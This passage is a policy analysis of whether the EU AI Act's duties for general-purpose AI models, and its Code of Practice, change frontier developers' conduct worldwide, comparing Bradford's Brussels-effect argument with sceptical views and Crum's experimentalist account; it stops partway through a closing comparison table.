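# Do EU rules for general-purpose AI models change what frontier developers do worldwide?

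## The EU's duties for general-purpose AI models and what worldwide spillover would mean

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of its articles deal with AI systems, meaning finished products such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V deals with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. These models can perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. Since 2 August 2025, their developers have had to document them, keep a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are harms on a scale that could affect the Union's market, public health or security.

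Few of the leading developers are European, and a developer usually sells much the same model in every country. An EU duty might therefore change the models people use in Brazil or Japan. It might also only add paperwork in Europe, or require what the developer was already doing. The effect can differ from one duty to the next, depending on who has to comply, what they have to produce, and who gets to see it.

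### Which companies and models the rules cover

Under Article 2, the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. It calls them "providers", meaning those who develop a model, or have one developed, and place it on the market under their own name, for money or free of charge. This wording is from Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm's copy of the Act with the July 2026 changes.

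"Placing on the market" means making the model available in the Union for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for providers lists the usual routes: an API (a connection through which other software calls the model), a download, a cloud service, or an application that contains the model. So a company cannot avoid the duties by offering Europeans only a chatbot rather than the model itself. The Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes a narrow exception for a provider that builds a model into its own system. The model stays outside the rules if the provider uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if nobody's rights are affected. Models with systemic risk do not qualify.

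Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act, but some duties towards the Commission can begin while a model is still in training.

The two tiers are based on training compute, the number of elementary arithmetic operations used to train a model. For the lower tier, the Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 operations, roughly the amount needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large dataset. This test is only a guide, because the guidelines allow for general-purpose models that fail it and other models that pass it, and they do not bind the courts. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and then it has to document only its own changes.

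The higher figure, 10^25 operations, is in the Act itself. Article 51 presumes that a model above this threshold has "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so classifies it as a model with systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, but it bears the burden of proof. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It can change the threshold as technology changes, but had not done so by July 2026.

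### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose model, Article 54 to those based outside the EU, and Article 55 only to providers of models with systemic risk.

| Duty | Article | Who receives the result | Do open-weight models escape? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation on how the model works, its training, testing, computing power and energy use | 53(1)(a) | AI Office and national authorities, on request | Yes, below the systemic-risk tier |
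| Give firms that build on the model information about its capabilities, limits and integration | 53(1)(b) | Those downstream firms | Yes, below the systemic-risk tier |
| Keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs from text and data mining | 53(1)(c) | No duty to publish in the Act | No |
| Publish a summary of the content used for training, on an official template | 53(1)(d) | The public | No |
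| Appoint a representative in the Union | 54 | AI Office | Yes, below the systemic-risk tier |
| Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) | 55(1)(a) | No duty to publish in the Act | No |
| Assess and mitigate systemic risks | 55(1)(b) | No duty to publish in the Act | No |
| Track serious incidents and report them | 55(1)(c) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
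| Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | 55(1)(d) | No duty to publish in the Act | No |

The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive lets rightsholders opt their works out of automated copying, and the AI Act requires providers to detect and respect those opt-outs with "state-of-the-art technologies".

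An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Only some of these models qualify for the exemption. The developer must publish the weights together with information on the architecture and on how to use the model, under a licence that lets people use, modify and redistribute it. The Commission adds that the developer must do this without monetising the model. A licence that forbids certain users or uses would seem not to qualify. A model that qualifies still needs a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and its provider loses the exemption entirely if the model is also in the systemic-risk tier.

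The training-data summary is the only item in the table that developers must make public. The rest goes to regulators or business customers, or stays in the company's files, and regulators must keep the documentation they obtain confidential. To judge whether the Act has changed a developer's conduct, outsiders have to rely on that summary and whatever else the developer chooses to publish.

### The Code of Practice and what signing it does

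Articles 53 and 55 are short, and a phrase like "assess and mitigate" gives engineers little guidance. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice provides more detail. Independent experts drafted it in a process open to companies, academics and civil society, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It has three chapters. The transparency chapter includes a form that providers can use to record the documentation required by Article 53. The copyright chapter sets out how to meet the copyright duty. The safety and security chapter, by far the most demanding, applies only to models with systemic risk and covers matters such as written safety frameworks and reports to the AI Office.

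The Code is voluntary, but a provider may rely on it to demonstrate compliance until the EU's standards bodies publish a harmonised standard. Following the Code counts as evidence of compliance, but only a harmonised standard would create a formal presumption that the provider conforms to the law. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that signing does not remove a company's other obligations under EU law, especially on copyright.

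Signatories mainly gain easier supervision. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code, the AI Office focuses on whether they keep their commitments. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by other adequate means, for instance with a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information and model access. The Code therefore serves as a benchmark even for companies that reject it. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and one that opts out of a chapter loses the benefit only for that chapter.

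### Who signed, who refused, and why

In September 2026, the Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, as well as smaller European and North American firms such as Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs and Cohere. The page separately listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta was not listed, nor were DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers.

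The list on the European Commission's page has shrunk from 28 names in April 2026 to 21. Eight have gone, including Accexible, Lawise and Humane Technology, and one, AI Studio Delta, has joined. The Commission gives no reason for the change. None of the eight developed frontier models, so the number of names is a poor measure of the Code's reach, whether it rises or falls.

In July 2025, in the weeks before the duties began, companies gave their reasons for signing the Code of Practice. Anthropic wrote that the Code advanced principles the company had long championed, and that the safety frameworks the Code requires "build upon" Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI called the Code a workable way to meet the EU's rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. In remarks reproduced by the Business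 & Human Rights Resource Centre, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that his company would probably sign and that it welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement with industry. Google signed but warned about the unintended consequences of parts of the Act, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Mistral, which had been among the European companies asking for a two-year delay to the Act, signed after the Commission declined.

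Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the company's refusal to sign the Code, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went further than the Act itself. xAI said that it supported AI safety and would sign the Code's chapter on safety and security, but it called other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an over-reach (The Star, 2025, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*). xAI must therefore prove its compliance on transparency and copyright by other means, and Meta must do so for all the duties the Code covers.

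These public statements are partly lobbying and are weak evidence of what a company later did. Still, it is striking that xAI, a company hostile to much of the Act, accepted the chapter with the heaviest technical demands but balked at copyright. Based on Anthropic's account, one possible explanation is that leading developers already had many of the safety processes in place. If so, signing that chapter may have changed their practices less than its length implies.

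### Three dates, and what the 2026 Omnibus left alone

The duties began on 2 August 2025. A provider releasing a new model from that day on had to comply at once, but for the first year the Commission had no power to compel or fine it. The AI Office would also regard signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand information, evaluate models, require changes and fine providers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Office had already been holding compliance talks with providers throughout the first year, so the change was less sharp than it sounds.

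Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. If a model released in 2024 still has no training-data summary in December 2026, its provider is not yet late.

In between, the EU amended the Act. The Digital Omnibus on AI appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later, according to the law firm Cooley. It moved none of the three dates, but it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices, until December 2027 or August 2028. Reports that the EU "delayed the AI Act" are true of these rules. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes both the delay and the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. The duties in Article 53 are also unchanged. The European Commission's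 *Article 53*, the official text as of 27 July 2026, marks no passage as amended.

### What would count as spillover

A "de facto Brussels effect" occurs when companies choose to apply EU rules worldwide, even though other countries haven't adopted them. For example, after the EU required a common charging port, Apple put USB-C on the iPhones it sells everywhere, although most countries had no such law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford, who coined the phrase "Brussels effect", distinguishes this from a "de jure" effect, in which foreign governments copy EU law.

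Spillover is harder to judge for AI models than for charging ports, because outsiders cannot see much of what the Act regulates. Each duty has five possible outcomes, and the outcome may differ from duty to duty within a single company.

In the full de facto Brussels effect, a developer applies changes made for EU law worldwide. For example, to meet the copyright duty, a developer might program its web crawler to skip every site whose owner has opted out under EU law. If it trains one model on the data collected and sells that model in every country, customers in Tokyo use a model shaped by a European rule. Safety testing could have the same result if a test carried out for the AI Office exposed a weakness and the developer fixed it in the model itself, not only in the European version of the product.

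Developers must publish a summary of their training data, which people anywhere in the world can read. The same is true of documents they publish voluntarily. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, days before enforcement began, OpenAI publicly set out how its safety, security and transparency work fits the Code. Outsiders everywhere can learn something from such a document, but its existence does not show that the developer built or tested anything differently. Publication is therefore a weaker kind of spillover than a change in the model.

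Providers do some compliance work only for Europe. Since August 2025, they have been sending information to the AI Office and discussing with it how they assess and reduce systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Regulators in Canada or India do not receive this information. Appointing a representative in the Union is also done only for Europe. The discussions are harder to classify, because the Commission's stated aim is to improve providers' practices, and those improvements may well apply worldwide.

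*Product withheld.* Because the duties apply to the Union market, a company can avoid them by staying out of it. Under the Commission's guidelines, as summarised by the trade publication PPC Land, the original developer remains responsible for a model that another firm builds into its own product, unless the developer has explicitly excluded distribution in the Union. A developer could, for example, release open weights under a licence that bars European users. The rest of the world would then get the model as the developer wanted it, and the EU rule would have changed only where it was available.

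A developer may already have been doing some of what the Code requires. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy nearly two years before it announced that it would sign the Code, so the Code cannot be the reason the policy exists, even though the policy now serves as evidence of compliance. The Code might explain a passage that a developer added to such a policy in late 2025, but so might SB 53, a Californian law in force since 1 January 2026 that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework.

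## The view that EU duties become developers' worldwide practice

The case for worldwide spillover is an argument about profit. In *The Brussels Effect*, Bradford (2012) argued that the EU can set rules for foreign markets without a treaty or help from other governments. A foreign company changes its product because it wants European customers, then finds it cheaper to sell the changed product everywhere. Nobody forces the company to adapt, and it may well dislike the rule, but it has to give up its European sales if it refuses. In *Exporting Standards* (2014), Bradford called these market pressures "involuntary incentives".

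Holders of this view usually start from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Bradford (2025) says in *Platform Strategies 2025 Closing Keynote* that all the leading American technology companies use it as their global privacy policy. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a more modest figure from a 2019 Princeton thesis, which found that 58% of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it elsewhere. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* also attributes much of the GDPR's influence abroad to legislatures that copied it, which is different from companies applying it worldwide.

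The EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech online may be a closer precedent, because it is voluntary, like the Code of Practice for AI models. Google, Facebook and other large platforms applied it worldwide.

When the Council of the EU approved the AI Act in 2024, it said the Act "can set a global standard", as quoted in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. Bradford was more careful in her 2025 talk, treating it as an open question whether companies that comply with the Act in the EU will also do so elsewhere.

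### Bradford's five conditions, applied to a frontier model

Bradford's theory has five conditions, and all of them must hold.

The EU market has to be large enough that a company would rather adapt than leave, and that depends on how much the company sells there. Bradford observed that EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals barely affected American carmakers, which sold almost no cars in the EU, while Japanese and Korean makers with many European customers adapted. Siegmann and Anderljung, in a report published a few months before ChatGPT came out, estimated the EU's share of the world AI market at 15% or more. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would be reluctant to give up a share that large. A Chinese developer with few paying customers in Europe is in much the same position as the American carmakers.

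The EU also needs regulators who understand the product and can punish companies that break the rules. In *Will the EU AI Act Shape Global Regulation?*, Almada (2025) doubts that the Act will match the GDPR's influence, but notes that the AI Office has hired legal and technical experts. Bradford herself sees enforcement as a weak point. She said in 2025 that when the GDPR took effect, the Irish regulator responsible for most of the American technology companies had a budget of $9 million, which by her estimate those companies made every ten minutes.

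To change practice worldwide, the EU's rules must be stricter than those elsewhere on at least some points, because a company that already obeys a stricter law has nothing to change. European copyright law, for example, gives rightsholders an opt-out and has no exception as broad as fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. The gap is narrower on safety frameworks, because California's SB 53 requires them too. In a case Bradford considered, two jurisdictions are each stricter on a different point, and a company that cannot offer separate versions of its product may follow a combination of rules stricter than either law.

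For EU rules to spread worldwide, what they regulate must also be unable to move away. A tax on financial transactions can drive trading to another country, but European consumers stay where they are. The AI Act's duties for models depend on where a provider sells the model, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its laboratory from Paris to San Francisco. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that a few Europeans might use a VPN, which disguises a user's location, to reach foreign AI services, and that some businesses might shift operations abroad. Developers might also launch elsewhere first and bring their products to Europe late. Over time that would shrink the market on which the EU's influence depends.

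Finally, the company must be unable or unwilling to offer different versions of its product in different markets. In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview, Bradford (2021) said this condition is the most useful for analysis because it explains why a company follows one rule everywhere in some cases and takes advantage of laxer rules in others. Splitting is sometimes legally impossible, since two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. It can also be technically difficult, or too expensive because the company loses economies of scale. Some companies could split their products but don't want customers elsewhere to think they matter less than Europeans.

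### One model, trained and tested once

A frontier model seems to meet this last condition unusually well. Training is slow and very expensive, but copies of the same weights can serve users worldwide. To satisfy the AI Office, a developer might test whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The result describes the weights, so it holds wherever the user is. A fix made by retraining also reaches every customer, unless the developer pays to keep the old model running.

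The argument is even stronger for the duty to protect models against cyberattack. A thief who copies the weights from a data centre in Texas gets the same model as one in Frankfurt, so securing only the European servers would achieve very little. The developer has to secure every copy and the staff accounts that give access to the weights.

Siegmann and Anderljung describe the general pattern as "early forking". A developer collects data, trains a model, adjusts it, tests it and puts it behind an interface. If a rule requires a change to the data or the training, the developer must carry out that step and every later one separately for a European version. If the rule affects only the interface, a separate version costs almost nothing. Tesla, for example, complied with European rules on driver assistance by reducing Autopilot's functions there through a software update, and left its cars elsewhere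 unchanged.

The argument is therefore stronger for tests than for the safeguards that follow them. A developer could respond to a bad test result by filtering the model's answers only for European users. Siegmann and Anderljung saw some pressure against this, because a company that finds a fault in its European product may feel compelled to fix it elsewhere, especially if an American court could conclude that it knew of the danger. They also speculated that a company might instead keep its European risk team separate so that the team's findings would not apply to products sold elsewhere. That would be hard to arrange when both products run on the same weights.

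### When a company makes one product and when it makes two

Siegmann and Anderljung divide the company's decision into two steps. It first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or to make a second, non-compliant one for the rest of the world. It will sell one product if that brings more profit outside the EU, that is, if

$$R_c - V_c > R_n - V_n - F_n - D$$

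The left side is the compliant product's profit outside the EU, which is its revenue there, $R_c$, minus the running costs of EU compliance, $V_c$. The right side is the profit from a separate product, which is its revenue, $R_n$, minus the running costs of meeting local rules, $V_n$, the fixed costs of meeting them, $F_n$, and the cost of maintaining two products, $D$.

The fixed cost of complying with EU law does not affect whether a developer follows an EU duty worldwide or only in the EU, because a developer that stays in the EU pays that cost either way. A developer could therefore follow an expensive duty worldwide and a cheap one only in the EU.

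The figures below are invented. They describe a developer that expects to earn 600 million euros from a model in the EU, before the cost of either of two duties. One is a safety evaluation, and the other is a restriction that removes a valuable body of text from the training data.

| Invented figures, in millions of euros | Safety evaluation | Data restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying in the EU | 20 | 50 |
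| Extra cost of applying the duty everywhere | 5 | 400 |
| Extra cost of a separate EU version | 60 | 150 |
| Total cost with one product worldwide | 25 | 450 |
| Total cost with two products | 80 | 200 |
| Profit lost by leaving the EU | 600 | 600 |

For the safety evaluation, the developer chooses to offer one version of the model worldwide. It has already paid for the tests, and extending the resulting safeguards to other countries costs 5 million for extra staff and monitoring, while keeping two versions would cost 60 million.

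The data restriction is different because it makes the model worse. If the developer applied it worldwide, customers outside Europe would buy less, and the developer would lose 400 million in profit. Training a second model only for Europe, on data that meets the restriction, would cost 150 million. The developer therefore sells that model in Europe and one trained without the restriction everywhere else.

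The outcome depends on these numbers. If a second training run cost 500 million, the developer would go back to one product and accept the data restriction everywhere, so rising training costs make Bradford's view more likely to hold. If its EU profit were only 100 million, it would withdraw from Europe over the data restriction but still carry out the safety evaluation. If a 2 million traffic filter satisfied the safety duty, it would save 3 million by using the filter only in Europe, though that saving could easily matter less than the developer's reputation.

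### The parts of the draft Act that seemed likely to spread

Siegmann and Anderljung applied this reasoning to the Commission's April 2021 draft. That draft had no duties for general-purpose models, and most of its requirements concerned high-risk systems such as hiring software, so their forecasts apply to today's duties for general-purpose models only by analogy.

They thought that risk management could spread because companies often manage risk centrally, and most of the cost may be upfront. A study for the Commission estimated that a new quality management system would cost 193,000 to 330,000 euros to set up and 71,400 euros a year to maintain. They expected documentation to spread because, once it is written, customers elsewhere may find it useful and few will object. They also thought that requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity were likely to spread, as long as these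 led to changes in the underlying model, cost little to extend and did not make the product worse for other customers. Under the final Act, developers of the most capable models have similar duties on risk, documentation and security.

Their forecast for data was less certain. Under the draft, training data should be representative and take account of the place where the system would be used. Changing the data means forking the product at the earliest stage, which favours a single product. But if the EU had required European training data, companies would have had to build separate models anyway. The final duties for general-purpose models do not require this, but a developer that lost a lot of valuable text to copyright opt-outs would face the choice in the right-hand column of the table.

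For general-purpose models as a whole, Siegmann and Anderljung judged a de facto effect "likely for some". The effect would depend partly on whether the final law covered such models, which it now does, and on whether compliance required changes as early as pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training.

### What developers should be doing if the view is right

Supporters of this view have some evidence. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in The Brussels Times, reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that cite the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, and American companies are the largest group among these. The article suggests that separate systems of AI governance for different markets may be too complex and legally risky. But any company that sells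 in Europe has to pay attention to the Act, so citing it is weak evidence of what the company does elsewhere. The analysis also covers corporate use of AI in general, and very few companies train frontier models.

Developers' conduct is a better test. If Bradford's argument holds for the Code's safety chapter, signatories should have changed their safety frameworks after July 2025, and the changes should apply in every market. A new threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks listed in the Code, would support the argument. An annex that applies only in the EU would be evidence against it, as would a framework that stayed the same because the developer already met the Code's standards, which is what some sceptics expect. The argument also implies that evaluations prompted by EU law would cover the model used worldwide, that their results would appear in public system cards, and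 that security measures would protect the weights wherever the developer keeps them.

If this view is right, a developer that trains one model for the world would probably respect European copyright opt-outs in all the data it collects for that model. If that proved too expensive, the developer would probably train a separate model for Europe or withhold some models from Europe. Most regional differences would probably be in features and interfaces, where they are cheap to make, and few would be in the weights.

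Developers' responses should also vary with what they stand to lose. Meta and xAI should behave much like the signatories, because the Act binds them too. Developers with few European customers should change less. If credible enforcement matters as much as Bradford thinks, developers that held back during the first year should have started to adapt around August 2026, when enforcement began.

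## The views that compliance stays in Europe or that the practice came first

Some sceptics accept that the AI Act makes developers do new things, but expect them to do so only for Europe. Others doubt that developers are doing much that is new. The two views are easy to confuse because both imply that a customer in Tokyo would notice nothing, but they cannot both be true of the same duty. If a developer was already testing its models before the Code of Practice existed, it has no new testing to confine to Europe.

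### Keeping compliance inside Europe

In August 2022, Alex Engler argued in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* that the Act would have a "limited Brussels Effect". He went through the draft provision by provision and asked how companies build each kind of product. He expected EU rules to shape everything a medical device maker produces, because a separate production line for non-European customers costs money. He also expected LinkedIn to apply the rules widely, because its algorithms learn from one worldwide network of users. But a firm that builds hiring software already makes separate models for different jobs and languages, so Engler thought it would probably follow the Act only for its European models. It might keep performance logs everywhere, since logging is cheap once the code exists, but it would have little reason to pay for human oversight outside the EU.

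ChatGPT came out three months later, and legislators responded by adding general-purpose models to the Act. By Engler's own reasoning, a frontier model looks more like LinkedIn than like hiring software. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought in July 2025 that providers were unlikely to train separate models for different jurisdictions. The argument that compliance stays in Europe therefore now has to rest on who sees the paperwork, where developers launch, and how little they can do and still comply, rather than on separate models.

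There is a good case that compliance paperwork stays in Europe. The Code's transparency chapter only recommends that signatories publish their model documentation, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Under the safety chapter, as CSET points out, signatories have to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and Model Reports only if a model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and then only as far as assessing or reducing systemic risk requires. A developer could therefore write a long Model Report for EU regulators and publish nothing from it.

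The report might also contain little information. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the Code lists the stages at which providers owe disclosure but lets them decide what is relevant. Her example is a capability test in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refused a dangerous task. OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was a cautious choice, and OpenAI disclosed it, but nothing required the company to present it as a choice and defend it.

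*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, compared 18 models from signatories with 21 from other developers. The signatories' models scored 27.6 on average and the others 26.3. Nearly all of the gap came from signatories' better documentation of permitted and intended uses, which companies selling access through an API need anyway. Signatories were no more open about training data or computing costs. Their 18 models came from only four companies, so the evidence is thin. It is also ambiguous, because public documents would look the same whether signatories had sent the AI Office a lot of new material or none.

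Developers can also launch a model late in Europe or keep it out entirely, and some have already withheld products there. Forecasters at the AI Futures blog, who expect very rapid AI progress, think this could become more common. Companies may release fewer models to the public as those models become more valuable for their own research. Developers produce no Model Report for a model that never reaches the EU market.

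Other governments could make it harder to confine compliance to Europe by passing similar laws, since a company gains little from a separate European version if half its other markets have the same rule. Few have done so. CEPA, a think tank, found that Peru had echoed the EU's approach and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, both of which were stuck in the legislature. South Korea's AI law uses some of the same terms, but its maximum fine is about 21,000 euros. Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* adds that the Act leaves large gaps on malicious uses of AI, which makes it a poor template. Even without similar laws elsewhere, CEPA concedes, a few large companies might still find it cheaper to build a single version to EU specifications.

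The view that compliance stays in Europe is weakest on duties that affect the model itself or the security of its weights. Anthropic also now keeps its legal duties and its own judgement in separate documents, a division this view would not predict. Its Frontier Compliance Framework serves SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and covers harmful manipulation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary and may differ from what the law requires. Both documents are public, and Anthropic does not describe the compliance framework as applying only in Europe.

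### Doing it before the Code

OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, its July 2025 announcement that it would sign, presents the other sceptical view, that the practice came before the Code. It says that signing "reinforces" measures the company had already pioneered. OpenAI had published its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles severe risks, in 2023 and updated it in April 2025. It had long issued system cards with major releases and brought in outside experts for adversarial testing, or red-teaming. OpenAI also said that this work had informed the Code. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind for severe risks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and Google DeepMind had one within about a year. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published a year after the company signed, still describes the Code as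 building on its earlier work.

Any influence that companies had on the Code should be visible in how it was drafted. The thirteen experts who wrote the text took comments from about a thousand participants. A joint investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, reported by Euronews (2025), concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" and used them to weaken the rules for advanced AI. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) says that the Commission gave a few American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to a late draft. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, calling the Code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs".

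Industry practice also entered the text through the standard it sets for safety measures. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter itself, says that appropriate measures will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". In a field this young, the leading developers largely determine that standard.

Still, the lobbying is some evidence against this view, because companies don't usually spend months weakening a text that only describes what they do. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even Google, which signed the Code, warned that it risked slowing AI development in Europe. But such complaints don't prove that the demands were new. A company may willingly run a test every year and still object to a regulator who can fine it for skipping one. Nemitz and Oueslati also describe a habit of complaining first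 and complying later. Google once said it could not handle requests under Europe's right to be forgotten, and now it removes hundreds of thousands of items a year. Both the complaints and signatories' claims that they were already doing the work should therefore be read with caution.

Parts of the Code were new in July 2025. In AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), Henry Papadatos, who had given feedback on the drafts, wrote that no company's framework fully covered the Code's four systemic risks. Anthropic's did not address manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. The Code also calls for risk modelling, which means setting out step by step how a model could lead to a particular harm, and for an estimate of how probable and severe that harm is. Developers had mostly done something different and easier, which was to check whether a model's test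 scores crossed a capability threshold. The Code also added outside evaluators. CSET likewise judged that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices".

The claim that the Code codified industry practice is largely right about the Code's form but less convincing about its content. On form, Papadatos himself compares the Code's framework to the companies' existing safety policies, and its Model Report to their model cards. Judging how far the content differs requires a clause-by-clause comparison like the one *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* made for the third draft. The section on the measured baseline of 2025 practice will discuss that comparison.

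### Crum's alternative: regulators and firms learning from each other

Ben Crum, of the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, also doubts that the EU will export its rules, but his reasons differ from those of both groups of sceptics. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* he borrows the idea of "experimentalist governance" from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. In this model, several governments face the same problem, but none knows which tools work or can set rules for the others. Each tries something, watches the rest and copies selectively. Over time they may converge on what works, or stay different where their circumstances differ.

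Crum thinks AI fits this description better than data protection did. Privacy law had decades of precedent before the GDPR, whereas nobody can yet list AI's risks with confidence. Companies also want some regulation because they can't build public trust in their products on their own. The Act is mostly procedural. It requires providers to assess, document and justify, and leaves much of the substance for later. Fines come at the end of a long exchange in which the provider can respond and correct the problem. The Code fits his view well because companies and experts who helped write it brought in knowledge from markets outside the EU.

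Crum expects the Act to influence practice abroad, more by example than by market pressure, so he disagrees with those who think compliance stays in Europe. He also disagrees with those who say the Code only records what companies already did. He thinks a method might start in a company, enter the Code in a stricter form, reach another regulator and come back to Europe in a later revision. Chatham House similarly urges the AI Office to share lessons from the drafting with regulators elsewhere, including those that don't want to copy the Act.

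Part of Crum's case applies poorly to frontier models. He argues that companies can easily vary AI products between markets and that the industry will stay fragmented, but his examples are applications built into phones, cars and medical devices. Models with systemic risk come from a few developers and are much harder to vary between markets. His theory is also hard to refute, since mutual learning can explain both convergence and continued difference. The theory would gain support if a later version of the Code adopted a method first required in California, or if regulators outside Europe adopted the Code's approach to risk modelling.

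### How codifying old practice can still change conduct

Even if the Code only recorded what companies were already doing when they signed it, it could matter later by limiting how far they cut back. For example, a developer might spend six weeks testing whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, under a rule that in effect requires four (the numbers are invented). Signing changes nothing at first. A year later, a rival is releasing models faster and the developer wants to cut the tests to one week, but because of the rule it stops at four. The rule has preserved three weeks of testing, yet anyone comparing practice before and after would see a decline from six weeks to four.

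Anthropic (2025) made this argument about California's SB 53, writing that without the law, developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. When it published its compliance framework that December, Anthropic added that the law keeps companies from quietly abandoning these commitments later. The same reasoning applies to the EU, but if both laws require the same thing, either one might be what prevents the retreat, which is one of the problems that tests of causation have to address.

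Earlier promises had no legal backing. The AI Futures blog points out that companies enforced their own safety frameworks, and that even Anthropic, which it considers relatively serious about them, had already backed away from one of its original commitments. The think tank interface likewise contrasts the Code, which is backed by a law that regulators can enforce, with the voluntary commitments of the Seoul summit and the G7. But the Code's protection is partial, because signatories decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable. They have to define that level in advance, which stops them from changing it just before a launch, but they could still rewrite the framework between launches. Anthropic could also loosen its voluntary policy without changing its compliance document.

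A rule based on the leading developers' practice also requires other developers to do more. xAI, the obvious example, had no official safety policy until August 2025, according to the AI Futures blog. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) dates the company's framework to 20 August, less than three weeks after the duties began, while the OpenAI and Anthropic versions in the same comparison are from April and May. The timing suggests the duties may have prompted xAI's framework, but dates can mislead. Meta's framework is from 14 July, four days after the Commission published the Code, yet Meta refused to sign the Code.

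The "state of the art" wording could keep pushing lagging developers to improve. The AI Futures blog expresses the hope that whenever one developer improves its tests, the AI Office can ask the others to match them. This depends on the Office learning about the improvement and being willing to press the others. The wording would offer less protection if all the leading developers cut back together and the Office compared each only with its peers.

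Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati expect American courts to treat the Code as a standard of reasonable care, so a developer that ignored it could lose a negligence case. If they are right, codifying the leading developers' existing practices would raise the legal risk for other developers, even where the AI Act does not apply.

### Where the three camps disagree about facts

The table compares the two sceptical views with the view that EU duties become worldwide practice. A view can be right about one duty and wrong about another. Published documents can help answer the first four questions, but the last is about something nobody can observe directly.

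| Question of fact | EU duties become worldwide practice | Compliance stays in Europe | The practice came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did developers start doing anything new because of the Code? | Yes, including new tests and safeguards | Yes, but mostly paperwork for the AI Office | Very little |
| Did the model sold outside the EU change? | Yes, because customers everywhere get the same weights | No, developers changed documents, features or launch dates | No, the safeguards were already in it |
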